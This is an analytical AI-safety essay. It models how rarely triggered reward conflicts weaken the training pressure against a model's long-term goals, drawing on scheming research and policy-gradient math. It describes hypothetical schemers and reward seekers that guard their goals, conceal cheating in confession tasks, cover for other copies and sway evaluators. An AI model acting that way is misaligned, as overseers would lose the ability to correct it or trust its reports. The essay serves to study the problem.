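# The gradient signal from rare reward conflicts in stochastic gradient descent

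## When a long-horizon goal costs reward during training

A reward conflict is a training episode in which an AI model earns less reward by acting on a long-term goal than by not acting on it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network, makes low-reward behavior less likely, so each time the model acts on its goal in a conflict and loses reward, it becomes somewhat less likely to do so again. If conflicts come up constantly, one would expect the model to eventually stop acting on its goal in them. This is much less obvious if they come up once in a hundred thousand episodes.

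The question comes from a debate in AI safety about whether advanced models might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith (2023) calls scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, he gave a subjective probability of about 25% that this would happen, given ordinary training methods and a model that is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the end of its training episodes. Pursuing such a goal sometimes reduces reward, which is one reason to doubt that models will end up with one. The strength of that reason depends on how often the goal reduces reward, and by how much.

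### How training changes behavior

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step down its slope.

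The exact gradient is an average over all the training examples, and for large problems, as *Coupling Adaptive Batch Sizes with Learning Rates* (2016) points out, computing it is inefficient or impossible. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random sample instead, the minibatch, and uses the average gradient over that sample as an estimate. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the update in its barest form, with a single random example i:

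w ← w − α ∇f_i(w)

Here w is the parameters, ∇f_i(w) is the gradient on example i, and α is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the step size. The estimate is correct on average, but its error varies from draw to draw. Something that occurs in one example in a million is missing from about 999 of every 1,000 minibatches of a thousand examples, so those minibatches contain no information about it.

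Reinforcement learning replaces the loss on known examples with a reward for what the model does. The model's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. Policy-gradient methods let the model sample some behavior, record the reward, and shift the parameters so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely and badly rewarded behavior less so. The classic method of this kind is REINFORCE, whose update, in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comes to this:

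w ← w + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy π gives the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. G is the reward that followed, and the baseline b is a reference level, such as the model's average reward in that situation. G − b is called the advantage. (The sign is now a plus because the aim is to increase reward rather than decrease loss.) If a model averages 0.6 on a task and b is that average, an attempt that scores 0.9 has an advantage of +0.3, so the update makes it more likely, while an attempt that scores 0.2 has an advantage of −0.4 and becomes less likely.

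Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so the term ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own choices, and so does any fixed multiple of it. The baseline does change how much the updates vary. If two actions earn 100 and 101, then without a baseline, whichever one the model samples gets a large upward push, and sampling noise hides the one-point difference, which is the only thing worth learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimates, though not of the rewards themselves. The policy gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the approach.

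An update uses only behavior that the model sampled, so training never directly penalizes an action that the model would take but has had no occasion to take. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, the reward for a whole episode multiplies the gradient for every action in it. If one action slightly lowered the reward, its effect is mixed with the effects of everything else that went well or badly in the same episode.

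### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time over which the outcomes of a model's actions can affect the gradients it receives. A gradient can depend only on things that have already happened, so if a training run began on January 1, 2023 and finished on July 1, the incentivized episode could last at most six months, and it could be much shorter.

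A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode has ended. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes might learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time." A model with either goal would pick up coins for most of the ten minutes, so the long-term goal might earn about as much reward as the short-term one. Even if it earned somewhat less, training might not remove it.

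Carlsmith gives one simple explanation for why a model would learn the longer goal, which is that goals have no time limit by default. If a model has five minutes for a math problem, the natural goal is to solve the problem, with no five-minute limit attached. He adds that a model may track time in training by something like tokens or simulated steps, which need not match the calendar time he uses to define the episode. For the gold coins, he offers two more specific explanations. The model may know nothing of other episodes, in which case the two goals lead to the same behavior. Or training may have offered few opportunities to trade coins now for coins later, which is a claim about how often the two goals conflict.

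The episode a developer defines may differ from the incentivized episode. A game of chess or a conversation with a user is a natural unit, but it is an open question whether the gradients also reflect what happens after it ends. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments he cites by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the point. Agents that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give, in close to 90% of cases. A developer who treated each day as a separate episode and counted every gift as a reward conflict would have badly overestimated how strongly training discouraged giving in those Q-learning runs.

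In a reply to Carlsmith, one reader fairly objected that the definition specifies which outcomes create the incentive but not what they incentivize. For example, a developer can reward a model now for actions that look likely to raise a company's profits over many years. Every gradient then depends on near-term events, yet the best-rewarded policy may be one that aims at long-run profit. Carlsmith grants that it is natural to speak of direct pressure toward the longer goal in such a case, though he still classes the goal as beyond-episode. So "no direct pressure" has to mean that distant outcomes have no causal effect on the gradients, not that no reward scheme could ever favor a distant goal.

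### The penalty argument

With that reading in place, Carlsmith's main reason for not expecting beyond-episode goals to arise on their own has two premises and a condition:

1. Training applies no direct pressure toward beyond-episode goals.
2. Training penalizes such goals to the extent that they lead the model to sacrifice reward within the episode.
3. The penalty holds absent training-gaming, that is, as long as the model does not choose its behavior in training because of what the training process rewards.

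He illustrates the penalty with the math problem. A model that wants someone to solve the problem eventually might decide that the best use of its five minutes is to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter scores nothing as an answer, its advantage is negative, and the update makes letter-writing less likely. But a model that understands its training could pass up the letter and keep the goal.

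Longer episodes do not weaken the argument. Carlsmith considers a model whose gradients depend on consequences a full month away. Such a model still receives no gradient from the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and it still loses reward if it neglects the month for the galaxies' sake. (He does suspect, for other reasons, that long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since they accustom the model to reasoning about distant consequences.)

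Carlsmith also mentions a less dramatic way to lose reward than writing the letter. A model with a beyond-episode goal may waste effort on consequences to which the gradients are insensitive, and so fall slightly short of the maximum reward. The two cases differ in size and frequency, which matters when quantifying them. Writing the letter forfeits the whole reward but requires an unusual situation, while idle planning for the far future might reduce the score by a fraction of a percent in a large share of episodes.

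The argument gives the direction of the pressure but not its size. Training penalizes the goal "to the extent" that it leads to a sacrifice, and that extent could be large or close to zero. If the model never meets a situation in which the two goals favor different actions, the second premise is true but has no effect. If it meets one such situation in a million episodes, the premise has some effect, but it may be smaller than the effect of random changes to the parameters from everything else. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith similarly allows that the costs of a schemer's extra reasoning could end up "in the noise" relative to other influences on the outcome of training.

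### Slack

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" for the degree to which training tolerates behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to an intense financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, and a high-slack process to a firm whose employees drink martinis at lunch and need to bring in some profit only sometimes. The argument that a "model would be leaving reward on the table" is a strong reason to think training will not produce that model when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high.

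He tentatively guesses that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows. He thinks it plausible that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data, and he leans toward wanting less of it because that gives more confidence about what sort of model comes out. He says of the concept, "I don't have a great way of making it much more precise," and adds that thinking in these terms might turn out to be misleading.

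He does distinguish slack from the variety of situations in training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where the only gold objects are coins. A model that collects any gold object then earns full reward, however little slack there is. To tell the two goals apart, the developer has to add something like a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than the coins. Slack concerns a model that sometimes goes after red things even though it sees the coins.

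Rare conflicts don't fit neatly into either category. If the gold cupcake appears in one episode in a million, the taste for gold objects in general no longer earns the maximum reward, so by Carlsmith's definitions it would now survive because of slack. Yet it may survive for nearly the same reason as before, because the model hardly ever meets the situation that would correct it. The term "slack" doesn't distinguish a penalty that is too small from one that is too infrequent, and these might call for different remedies. In the narrow case of a known kind of conflict, it should be possible to replace the term with a calculation.

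### Where conflicts could come from

Such a calculation requires a rough idea of which training tasks put a beyond-episode goal in conflict with reward. The most direct treatment is an early 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The post focuses on models that pursue reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker aims only at reward in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker aims at reward for some larger self, such as every running copy of the model with the same weights.

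Conflict can arise when a model is trained to report on what it did in another episode. Some developers train a model to "confess" after it finishes a task, rewarding it in a separate episode for an honest account of what it did. If the model found a way to cheat on the original task, an honest confession earns reward now but may lead the developers to fix the flaw, so later copies can't exploit it. A beyond-episode reward seeker therefore has a reason to conceal the cheating and accept a lower score.

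Conflicts also arise when several copies of a model work on one codebase. Developers will probably compute reward separately for each subtask, because that gives less noisy feedback on particular actions, so a copy that stops to help another loses reward of its own. Finally, a model might try to influence later episodes by swaying an evaluator, changing which tasks come up, or leaving clues for its successors. Even when this works, it tends to reduce reward in the current episode, because it uses up actions and reasoning and a monitor may occasionally catch it.

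The post's two contributors think these pressures may be weak or missing in current training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers runs each episode in isolation, so there are no other copies to help or protect, and a beyond-episode reward seeker could survive without hiding anything. The contributors do not expect this to last, because multi-agent training and training on live collaborative work both help build capable models. They do not count the conflicts in any actual training run, so their claim that conflicts are few is an informed impression.

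They also argue that long-term goals differ in how much a model is tempted to pursue them during training. A beyond-episode reward seeker can get some of what it aims at during training, since covering for another copy in a confession task is easy. A model whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips can do almost nothing toward it in a coding exercise, and if it understands this, it has no reason to try. The same tasks can therefore put strong pressure on one long-term goal and very little on another.

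Among near-future deployed models that pursue reward, the post's lead author tentatively puts 55% on on-episode reward seekers and 45% on beyond-episode reward seekers. The 45% is made up of 25% for those that guard their goal, by behaving well in training so that training will not change it, and 20% for those that don't. These are personal judgments, and they rest partly on a guess that some interaction between episodes seems likely in the training of near-future models, which is one of the stated reasons for favoring on-episode reward seekers. Somebody who expected episodes to stay isolated would have less reason to favor them.

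### Frequency, penalty and act rate

Three quantities describe how a reward conflict affects the gradient. The trigger frequency, f, is the share of training episodes that contain a conflict, whether or not the model acts on its goal. The penalty size, c, is the reward the model loses when it acts on the goal, as a share of the reward range. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the model writes a letter that scores 0 instead of a solution that would have scored 1, then c = 1. The act rate, q, is the probability that the model acts on the goal when a conflict arises.

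A developer who looks only at rewards sees the product of f and q, so it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose f is 1 in 10,000 and q is 20%. A run of one million episodes then contains 100 conflicts, and the model acts on its goal and loses reward in about 20 of them. If f is instead 1 in 100 and q is 0.2%, a run of the same length contains 10,000 conflicts, and the model again loses reward in about 20. The penalties are equally rare in both runs, but the first model acts on its long-term goal in about one in five conflicts, and the second in about one in 500.

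The trigger frequency f depends on the tasks and the goal, so developers can raise it by writing tasks that provoke the conflict, as they do in adversarial training. The act rate q is a property of the model, and the gradient changes it. With c at one half, the average loss in either run is f × q × c, or one hundred-thousandth of the reward range per episode. It is hard to judge by eye whether a loss that small can move q from 20% to nearly zero before training ends, or whether chance variation in the other 999,900 episodes of the first run would outweigh it.

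## The expected update from a rarely triggered penalty

A model with only one adjustable number is enough to work out how hard training pushes. Let θ be the log-odds that the model acts on its beyond-episode goal in a conflict, meaning the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q). Solving for q gives the logistic function:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The model acts on the goal in half of all conflicts when θ = 0, in 90% when θ = 2.2, and in 1% when θ = −4.6. Log-odds suit the problem because a language model computes a score for each option and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. With two options, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between the scores.

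Suppose that in a conflict the model either acts on the goal and loses c, or declines and loses nothing. Suppose also that θ has no effect on reward in any other episode. (This second assumption flatters the penalty, since a goal that earned reward in everyday episodes would also get a push in the other direction.) If R₀ is the average reward of a model that always declines, then:

expected reward = R₀ − f·c·q

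Training moves θ in the direction that raises expected reward, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope of the logistic function is dq/dθ = q(1 − q), so the expected update, the average change in θ from one training step, is:

E[Δθ] = −η·f·c·q·(1 − q)

### What each factor does

The formula is a special case of a result in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which applies to a softmax policy with a separate score for every action in every situation. The slope of expected reward with respect to one of these scores is the situation's frequency times the action's probability times the action's advantage. (A further constant for the discounting of future rewards equals one when an episode consists of a single decision.) In a conflict, the average reward is c·q below the maximum and acting on the goal earns c below the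 maximum, so the advantage of acting is −c(1 − q). Multiplying by f and q gives the formula above.

The factor f appears because the model can learn about conflicts only from episodes that contain one, and q appears because the model loses reward only when it acts on the goal. The factor 1 − q appears because training compares an action's reward with the model's average reward. If the model nearly always acts on the goal, its average is nearly as low as the reward for acting, so the difference is small.

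The effective step size η converts a slope into a change in log-odds. In a real network, θ is a function of all the parameters w. Plain gradient descent with learning rate α moves w by α times the slope times ∇θ, the gradient of θ with respect to w. To a first approximation, this changes θ by α‖∇θ‖² times the slope, so η = α‖∇θ‖². Two networks with the same learning rate can therefore have very different values of η for the same behavior, and one cannot determine η from the training configuration alone.

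Two papers from 2026 support the claim that the push shrinks in proportion to frequency. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, consider an environment in which a positive reward occurs with probability at most ε, whatever the policy. If no reward exceeds R_max, and no gradient of a log-probability is longer than κ, then the policy gradient has length at most:

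ε·R_max·κ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. To apply this to conflicts, one can describe the penalty as a bonus of c for declining, since adding a constant to the reward in every conflict leaves the average gradient unchanged. The bonus occurs in at most a share f of episodes, κ is 1 in the one-parameter model, and γ is 0, so the bound comes to f·c. The actual push is never more than a quarter of that, because q(1 − q) peaks at 1/4.

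Language model training isn't sparse in Cho and Tran's sense, because ordinary tasks give reward in a large share of episodes. The gradient as a whole therefore need not be small. But the gradient is a sum over episodes, and the bound still holds for the part that comes from conflicts.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) proves a related bound on total movement over many steps. The bound assumes that the model's samples keep coming from its initial distribution, which is roughly true early in training. It applies to directions in parameter space along which even successful samples carry little gradient. Over a run, the total movement along those directions is at most proportional to the probability of success, even if every update uses the exact gradient. A larger batch doesn't loosen this bound, since it only brings the estimated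 gradient closer to the exact one.

### Pushes from individual conflicts

The average gradient combines a small update from conflicts in which the model acts on its goal with a much larger one from conflicts in which it declines. Suppose q = 0.9, c = 1, and the baseline is the model's average reward in the conflict. When the model acts, it earns 0.1 less than the baseline, and the gradient on θ is −0.01. When it declines, it earns 0.9 more, and the gradient is −0.81. Weighting these gradients by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives −0.009 and −0.081, which add up to −0.09, the value of −c·q(1 − q).

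Nine-tenths of the expected update therefore comes from the one conflict in ten where the model declines. When q is high and the baseline is accurate, training mostly works by reinforcing the occasional proper answer rather than by punishing the model each time it writes the impassioned letter. With no baseline, and a reward of −1 for acting and 0 for declining, the gradient is −0.1 when the model acts and zero when it declines. The average is still −0.09, but all of it comes from punished actions.

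Developers often estimate the baseline by sampling a group of N attempts at the same task and averaging their rewards. Song and colleagues show that including an attempt in its own baseline multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/N, which is harmless because it only makes the step size slightly smaller. A more serious problem is that a group produces no update if every attempt earns the same reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. Song and colleagues derive this formula for second attempts that follow written feedback, but it also applies to a group of attempts at a conflict. With q = 0.9 and groups of eight, about 43% of groups consist entirely of letters and produce no update. With q = 0.99, about 92% do.

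### Why batch size does not change the mean

If a fraction f of episodes contain a conflict, a minibatch of B episodes contains f·B conflicts on average. The optimizer averages over the batch, so each conflict has weight 1/B in the gradient, and their expected total weight is f regardless of batch size.

For example, with f = 1/10,000 and batches of 1,000, about 90% of batches contain no conflict, and the rest usually contain one, with a weight of one-thousandth. With batches of 10, about 99.9% of batches contain no conflict, but any conflict that appears has a weight of one-tenth. The average weight on conflicts is one ten-thousandth in both cases. Batch size changes how unevenly the push arrives and how much random variation accompanies it.

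This holds for a fixed number of steps. If a developer fixes the total number of episodes, making batches ten times larger leaves a tenth as many steps, and the total push falls by a factor of ten unless the developer raises the learning rate. The result also fails if the program sums gradients over the batch instead of averaging them, since its updates then grow with B.

### When the model almost always acts on the goal

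The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at q = 0.9 and to about 0.001 at q = 0.999. The expected update is therefore about 250 times smaller for a model that acts on its goal in 999 of 1,000 conflicts than for one that does so in half of them, although the first model loses about twice as much reward.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the general form of this effect in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any input, the length of the expected gradient is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. The constant depends on the output length and on how sensitive the network's scores are to its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so an input on which the model reliably does badly gives almost no gradient. The same holds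 for PPO, a widely used variant of policy gradient, at the start of each iteration.

In the one-parameter model, the standard deviation of the reward in a conflict is c√(q(1 − q)). The slope, c·q(1 − q), is the variance divided by c, so it vanishes faster than the bound requires.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already knew softmax gradients vanish when a policy becomes nearly deterministic, but say this case is unlikely to matter for language models, whose outputs usually vary a lot. Their own result, that the gradient also vanishes when the reward doesn't vary, is more relevant to reward conflicts. A model could phrase its impassioned letter in thousands of ways, so its distribution over texts would be far from deterministic, but the gradient would still vanish if every version scored zero.

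Reinforcement learning can be slow even with exact gradients, so poor sampling is not the only obstacle. Razin and colleagues showed this on small classification tasks, where they could compute the expected gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained networks to spread their predictions over several randomly chosen labels per example. They then rewarded a single correct label, which for some examples was not among those labels. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised learning on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

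The difference comes from the factor 1 − q. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact learning dynamics of a small problem with two situations and two actions. If u is the probability of the correct action, the gradient contains a factor u(1 − u) under reinforcement learning but only 1 − u under supervised learning. The extra u is there because a reinforcement learner has to sample the correct action before it can learn from it. In a conflict the correct action is to decline, so this u is 1 − q. When the two situations shared a parameter and training started from low performance, about 20% of the reinforcement learning runs, but none of the supervised runs, hit a plateau where the rate of progress fell to 10⁻⁵ or less.

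In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) describes the same factor as a misallocation. When a batch contains many tasks and the baseline is zero, the expected policy gradient weights each task by the model's current chance of getting it right. An image that a classifier already labels correctly 99% of the time therefore gets more weight in the gradient than one it labels correctly half the time, even with infinitely many samples. Similarly, the conflicts in which the model is most committed to its goal get the least weight.

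Raising the learning rate doesn't fix how the update is divided among tasks, because it amplifies the updates from every other task too. On a question-answering dataset called NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried three learning rates between ten and a thousand times the default, and the average training reward fell from 0.101 to between 0.012 and 0.053. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537. Using only 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the steps in the supervised phase gave 96% of the reward that the full phase gave. By analogy, a few demonstrations of declining could restore the penalty's gradient when q is near 1, provided that the developers know which situations to demonstrate.

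### When the model almost never acts on the goal

The expected gradient also approaches zero near q = 0, but here the reason is that the model almost always declines and so is rarely penalized. At q = 0.01 the expected gradient is the same as at q = 0.99, but the average loss in a conflict is only 1% of c, so a developer who cares only about reward has little reason to be concerned.

The vanishing update matters more to someone who cares about the goal itself. A model with q = 0.01 still acts on its goal in one conflict in a hundred, and training reduces that rate more and more slowly. Supervised learning also slows down when q is small, because its factor of 1 − u equals q here and so goes to zero too.

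Some changes to the algorithm would weaken the push further. Osband argues that gradients pushing down a bad action the policy already avoids have limited value and mostly add noise. His method multiplies each gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the advantage and on how improbable the action was. With q = 0.01, c = 1, the average reward as baseline and his default settings, the multiplier is about 0.01 for a conflict in which the model acts on its goal. The method learned faster than standard policy gradients in his experiments, so developers could have good reasons to adopt something like it. As a side effect, this would protect goals that the model rarely acts on.

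### Solving for the act rate over time

The expected update gives the change at one moment. To find q after many steps, treat the small steps as a continuous movement and write t for the number of steps so far:

dθ/dt = −η·f·c·q(1 − q)

In terms of θ, the product q(1 − q) equals 1/(e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ)). Moving it to the other side gives:

(e^θ + 2 + e^(−θ)) dθ = −η·f·c dt

The left side is the derivative of e^θ − e^(−θ) + 2θ, a quantity worth calling G(θ). Integrating over T steps gives:

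G(θ at the end) = G(θ at the start) − f·c·η·T

G falls by the same amount, f·c·η, at every step. The act rate falls unevenly because G is steep when θ is far from zero in either direction, so the same drop in G moves θ very little there.

If q starts near 1, the term e^θ dominates and is approximately 1/(1 − q), so the number of steps needed to reach q = 0.5 is proportional to 1/(1 − q), where q is the starting value. This agrees with a result of Razin and colleagues for linear models, in which the time to learn the correct answer grows at least as fast as one over the square of the initial reward standard deviation. Supervised learning time grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. In the one-parameter model, moving q from 0.999 to 0.5 requires f·c·η·T of about 1,013 under reinforcement learning, while supervised examples of declining, with the same frequency and step size, would need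 a total of about 8.

Late in training θ is very negative, so −e^(−θ) dominates G, and e^(−θ) is approximately 1/q. This gives:

q ≈ 1 / (f·c·η·T)

Halving the act rate at this stage takes about as many further steps as the model has already taken. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of decline is typical of softmax policies. They show that, with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward is at most a constant divided by the number of steps. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a better analysis could not show a faster rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extends the upper bound to sampled gradients, on average over runs. According to that paper, the constant can be very large after a bad start.

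Mei and colleagues give an example of how a bad starting policy can slow learning, using three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the best action started at 1% and the second best at 5%, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. A model that could compromise in a conflict, say by solving most of the problem and adding a short letter, might get stuck in the same way. The one-parameter model can't show this because it has only two actions.

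Substituting the late-training approximation for q into the average loss per episode, f·c·q, gives 1/(η·T), which does not depend on the frequency f or the penalty c. Training therefore reduces the average loss from any sufficiently common conflict to about the same level. If the average loss from a conflict would be below that level even with q = 1, training has not had enough steps to change the behavior much.

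An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, removes the slow tail. Mei and colleagues show that with exact gradients the policy then approaches its endpoint exponentially fast. But with a bonus of strength τ, the act rate settles at 1/(1 + e^(c/τ)), or about 12% if τ is half of c, instead of continuing toward zero. The bonus counteracts the goal only in episodes where the choice comes up, so in the one-parameter model the speed of the approach is still proportional to f.

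### A run of 10,000 steps

Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps with batches of 1,000 episodes, or ten million episodes in total. Let η = 1 and c = 1, so that acting on the goal forfeits the entire reward range, and let q start at 0.9.

The starting log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.197, so G starts at 9 − 0.111 + 4.394 = 13.283. Over the run, G falls by f × 1 × 1 × 10,000. The final θ is the one that gives the new value of G.

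For f = 1/100, G falls by 100 to −86.717. This requires e^(−θ) to be about 78.0, since −78.0 + 0.013 − 8.714 is roughly −86.717. q is then 1/(1 + 78.0), or 0.013. For f = 1/1,000, G falls by 10 to 3.283, which gives θ = 0.780. For f = 1/10,000, G falls by 1 to 12.283, which gives θ = 2.104.

| Trigger frequency f | Conflicts in the run | Fall in G | Final θ | Final act rate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
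| 1/100 | 100,000 | 100 | −4.36 | 0.013 |
| 1/1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 1/10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

(The continuous approximation is safe here, because no average step moves θ by more than 0.0025.)

In the last row, the model meets about 1,000 conflicts, acts on its goal in about 900 of them, and loses all of its reward each time, yet its act rate falls by only one percentage point. The drop is small because each conflict shares its batch with 999 other episodes. Averaging over the batch reduces a conflict's average gradient from −0.09 to −0.00009, so 1,000 conflicts move θ by only about −0.09.

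With f = 1/10,000, q would take about 133,000 steps to fall to 0.5, about 266,000 to reach 0.1, and about 1.2 million to reach 0.01. With f = 1/1,000, each of these takes a tenth as long. If q starts at 0.99 instead of 0.9, reaching 0.5 at f = 1/1,000 takes about 108,000 steps instead of 13,000.

The same method applies to the earlier run of one million episodes with f = 1/10,000, c = 1/2 and q = 20%. With batches of 1,000 and η = 1, that run has 1,000 steps, so G falls by 0.05 and q falls from 20% to about 19.9%.

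In this toy model, η = 1 is an illustrative value, not one measured in a real network. The results depend heavily on η, because only the product f·c·η·T matters. If η were 100, the run with f = 1/10,000 would end at q = 0.013, and if η were 0.01, the run with f = 1/100 would end at 0.89. The calculation also holds η constant, although most training runs reduce the learning rate over time. It follows only the average path, so it leaves out random changes to θ from episodes without a conflict.

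## Minibatch noise and the frequency at which the signal is lost

The run with f = 1/10,000 lowered the act rate from 90% to 89%, a change of about −0.09 in θ. That figure follows the average path. Actual runs deviate from it because each draws its own conflicts, and because the other 9,999 episodes in each 10,000 also change parameters that θ depends on. If these chance movements typically add up to 0.01, the penalty has a small but dependable effect, but if they add up to 1, nobody could detect the penalty by comparing the model before and after training.

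The change in θ over a run is random for two reasons. First, the number of conflicts varies, and so does whether the model acts on its goal in each one. Second, ordinary episodes add background noise. A coding exercise has nothing to do with the model's long-term goal, but its gradient changes parameters that the model also uses in conflicts, so it moves θ slightly up or down. The background noise σ is the standard deviation of one such episode's contribution to θ. The calculations below assume that these contributions average to zero.

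### Noise from the conflicts themselves

Suppose first that ordinary episodes have no effect on θ at all. Song and colleagues prove a lemma that fits this case. It concerns a reward that is zero except in some event of probability ε. Let Z be the gradient from one sampled episode along any fixed direction in parameter space. They define the per-sample signal-to-noise ratio as:

SNR = |E[Z]| / √E[Z²]

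The lemma states that this ratio is at most √ε. To prove it, note that Z is zero whenever the event does not occur. Averaging over all episodes therefore multiplies the average within the event by ε, both for Z and for its square:

E[Z] = ε·E[Z | event]

E[Z²] = ε·E[Z² | event]

Dividing the first by the square root of the second leaves one factor of √ε:

SNR = √ε · |E[Z | event]| / √E[Z² | event]

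The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the fraction on the right is at most 1. (The denominator is a root mean square, not a standard deviation, but for rare events the two nearly coincide. With ε = 1/100, using the standard deviation changes the bound from 0.1 to 0.1005.)

The proof requires only that the gradient be zero outside the event. Whatever the baseline, the conflicts' contribution to θ is zero in episodes without a conflict. The event can therefore be "the episode contains a conflict," and the ratio of push to noise in a single episode is at most √f. With f = 1/10,000, the noise is at least 100 times the push.

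The act rate q determines how close the ratio comes to the bound. With the average reward as baseline, the gradient on θ is −c(1 − q)² when the model acts on its goal and −cq² when it declines. At q = 0.5 both equal −c/4, so every conflict gives the same gradient and the ratio reaches √f. At q = 0.9 most of the gradient comes from the one conflict in ten where the model declines, and the ratio falls to 0.35√f. If the baseline were the reward for declining instead, the ratio at q = 0.9 would be 0.95√f, because nine conflicts in ten would give the same small gradient. A baseline usually reduces noise, but the average reward is not the best baseline here.

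Song and colleagues conclude that finding the sign of the gradient requires on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) samples, where δ is the acceptable probability of error. Their proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded random quantities strays far from its mean. The proof shows that this many samples is enough, but not that fewer would fail. A simpler argument gives a lower limit. The probability that n episodes contain no conflict is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn), and a run without conflicts carries no information about the penalty. Keeping that probability under 5% takes about 3/f episodes. So, considering only the noise from the conflicts themselves, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/f.

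### How a weak push adds up

*SPEED-RL* (2025), a paper on choosing training problems for reasoning models, points out that a single update brings negligible improvement as the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate approaches zero. But a training run has thousands of updates, and the signal and the noise accumulate at different rates.

At a constant learning rate, the expected updates all point the same way, so if they are equal in size, T steps move θ by an average of T times the expected update. The random changes point both ways and partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, so their standard deviation after T steps is √T times that of one step. The ratio of drift (the expected movement) to noise therefore grows as √T. Song and colleagues do the same calculation for a model that learns to predict written feedback. Their expression for the average squared movement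 has a noise term proportional to T and a drift term proportional to T².

Take the running example with f = 1/1,000, σ = 0.1, η = 1, c = 1, q = 0.9 and batches of 1,000. The expected change in one step is −0.00009. Averaging over 1,000 independent episodes divides the background noise by √1,000, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0032, or 35 times the expected change. After 10,000 steps, the push has grown ten-thousandfold to −0.9, while the noise has grown only a hundredfold to 0.32. A penalty that nobody could have detected in any single batch ends up almost three times as large as the noise. (On the path computed earlier the push is even larger, −1.42, because q(1 − q) rises as q falls toward one half.)

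### Background noise and the noise floor

Both sources of noise fit into one formula. Let m = c·q(1 − q) be the size of the average gradient within a conflict, and let v be the average squared gradient within a conflict. A run of T steps with batches of B contains n = B·T episodes. As long as q does not change much, its signal-to-noise ratio is approximately:

SNR = f·m·√n / √(σ² + f·v)

The effective step size η cancels because it multiplies the push and the noise alike. B and T appear only through their product, so for a given number of episodes it makes no difference to the ratio whether the developer uses a few large batches or many small ones. Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for n gives the number of episodes at which the push matches the noise:

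n = v/(f·m²) + σ²/(f²·m²)

The first term comes from the conflicts' own noise and grows as 1/f. The second comes from the background and grows as 1/f². When conflicts become ten times rarer, the first term rises tenfold and the second a hundredfold. This is because the conflicts' own noise becomes rarer along with the conflicts, while ordinary episodes go on adding the same noise as before. With q = 0.9, c = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula becomes:

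n = 8.1/f + 1.23/f²

The background term is larger whenever f is below about 0.15, which includes every rare conflict. With f = 1/10,000, the conflicts' own noise requires 81,000 episodes and the background about 123 million.

The example run has only ten million. Its background noise adds up to σ·√(T/B) = 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 log-odds units. The expected change is −0.09, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.3. If the random change is normally distributed, about 38% of such runs end with θ higher than it started, so the model acts on its goal more often than before despite some 900 penalties. A random change of one standard deviation down or up puts the final act rate at 86% or 92%, respectively.

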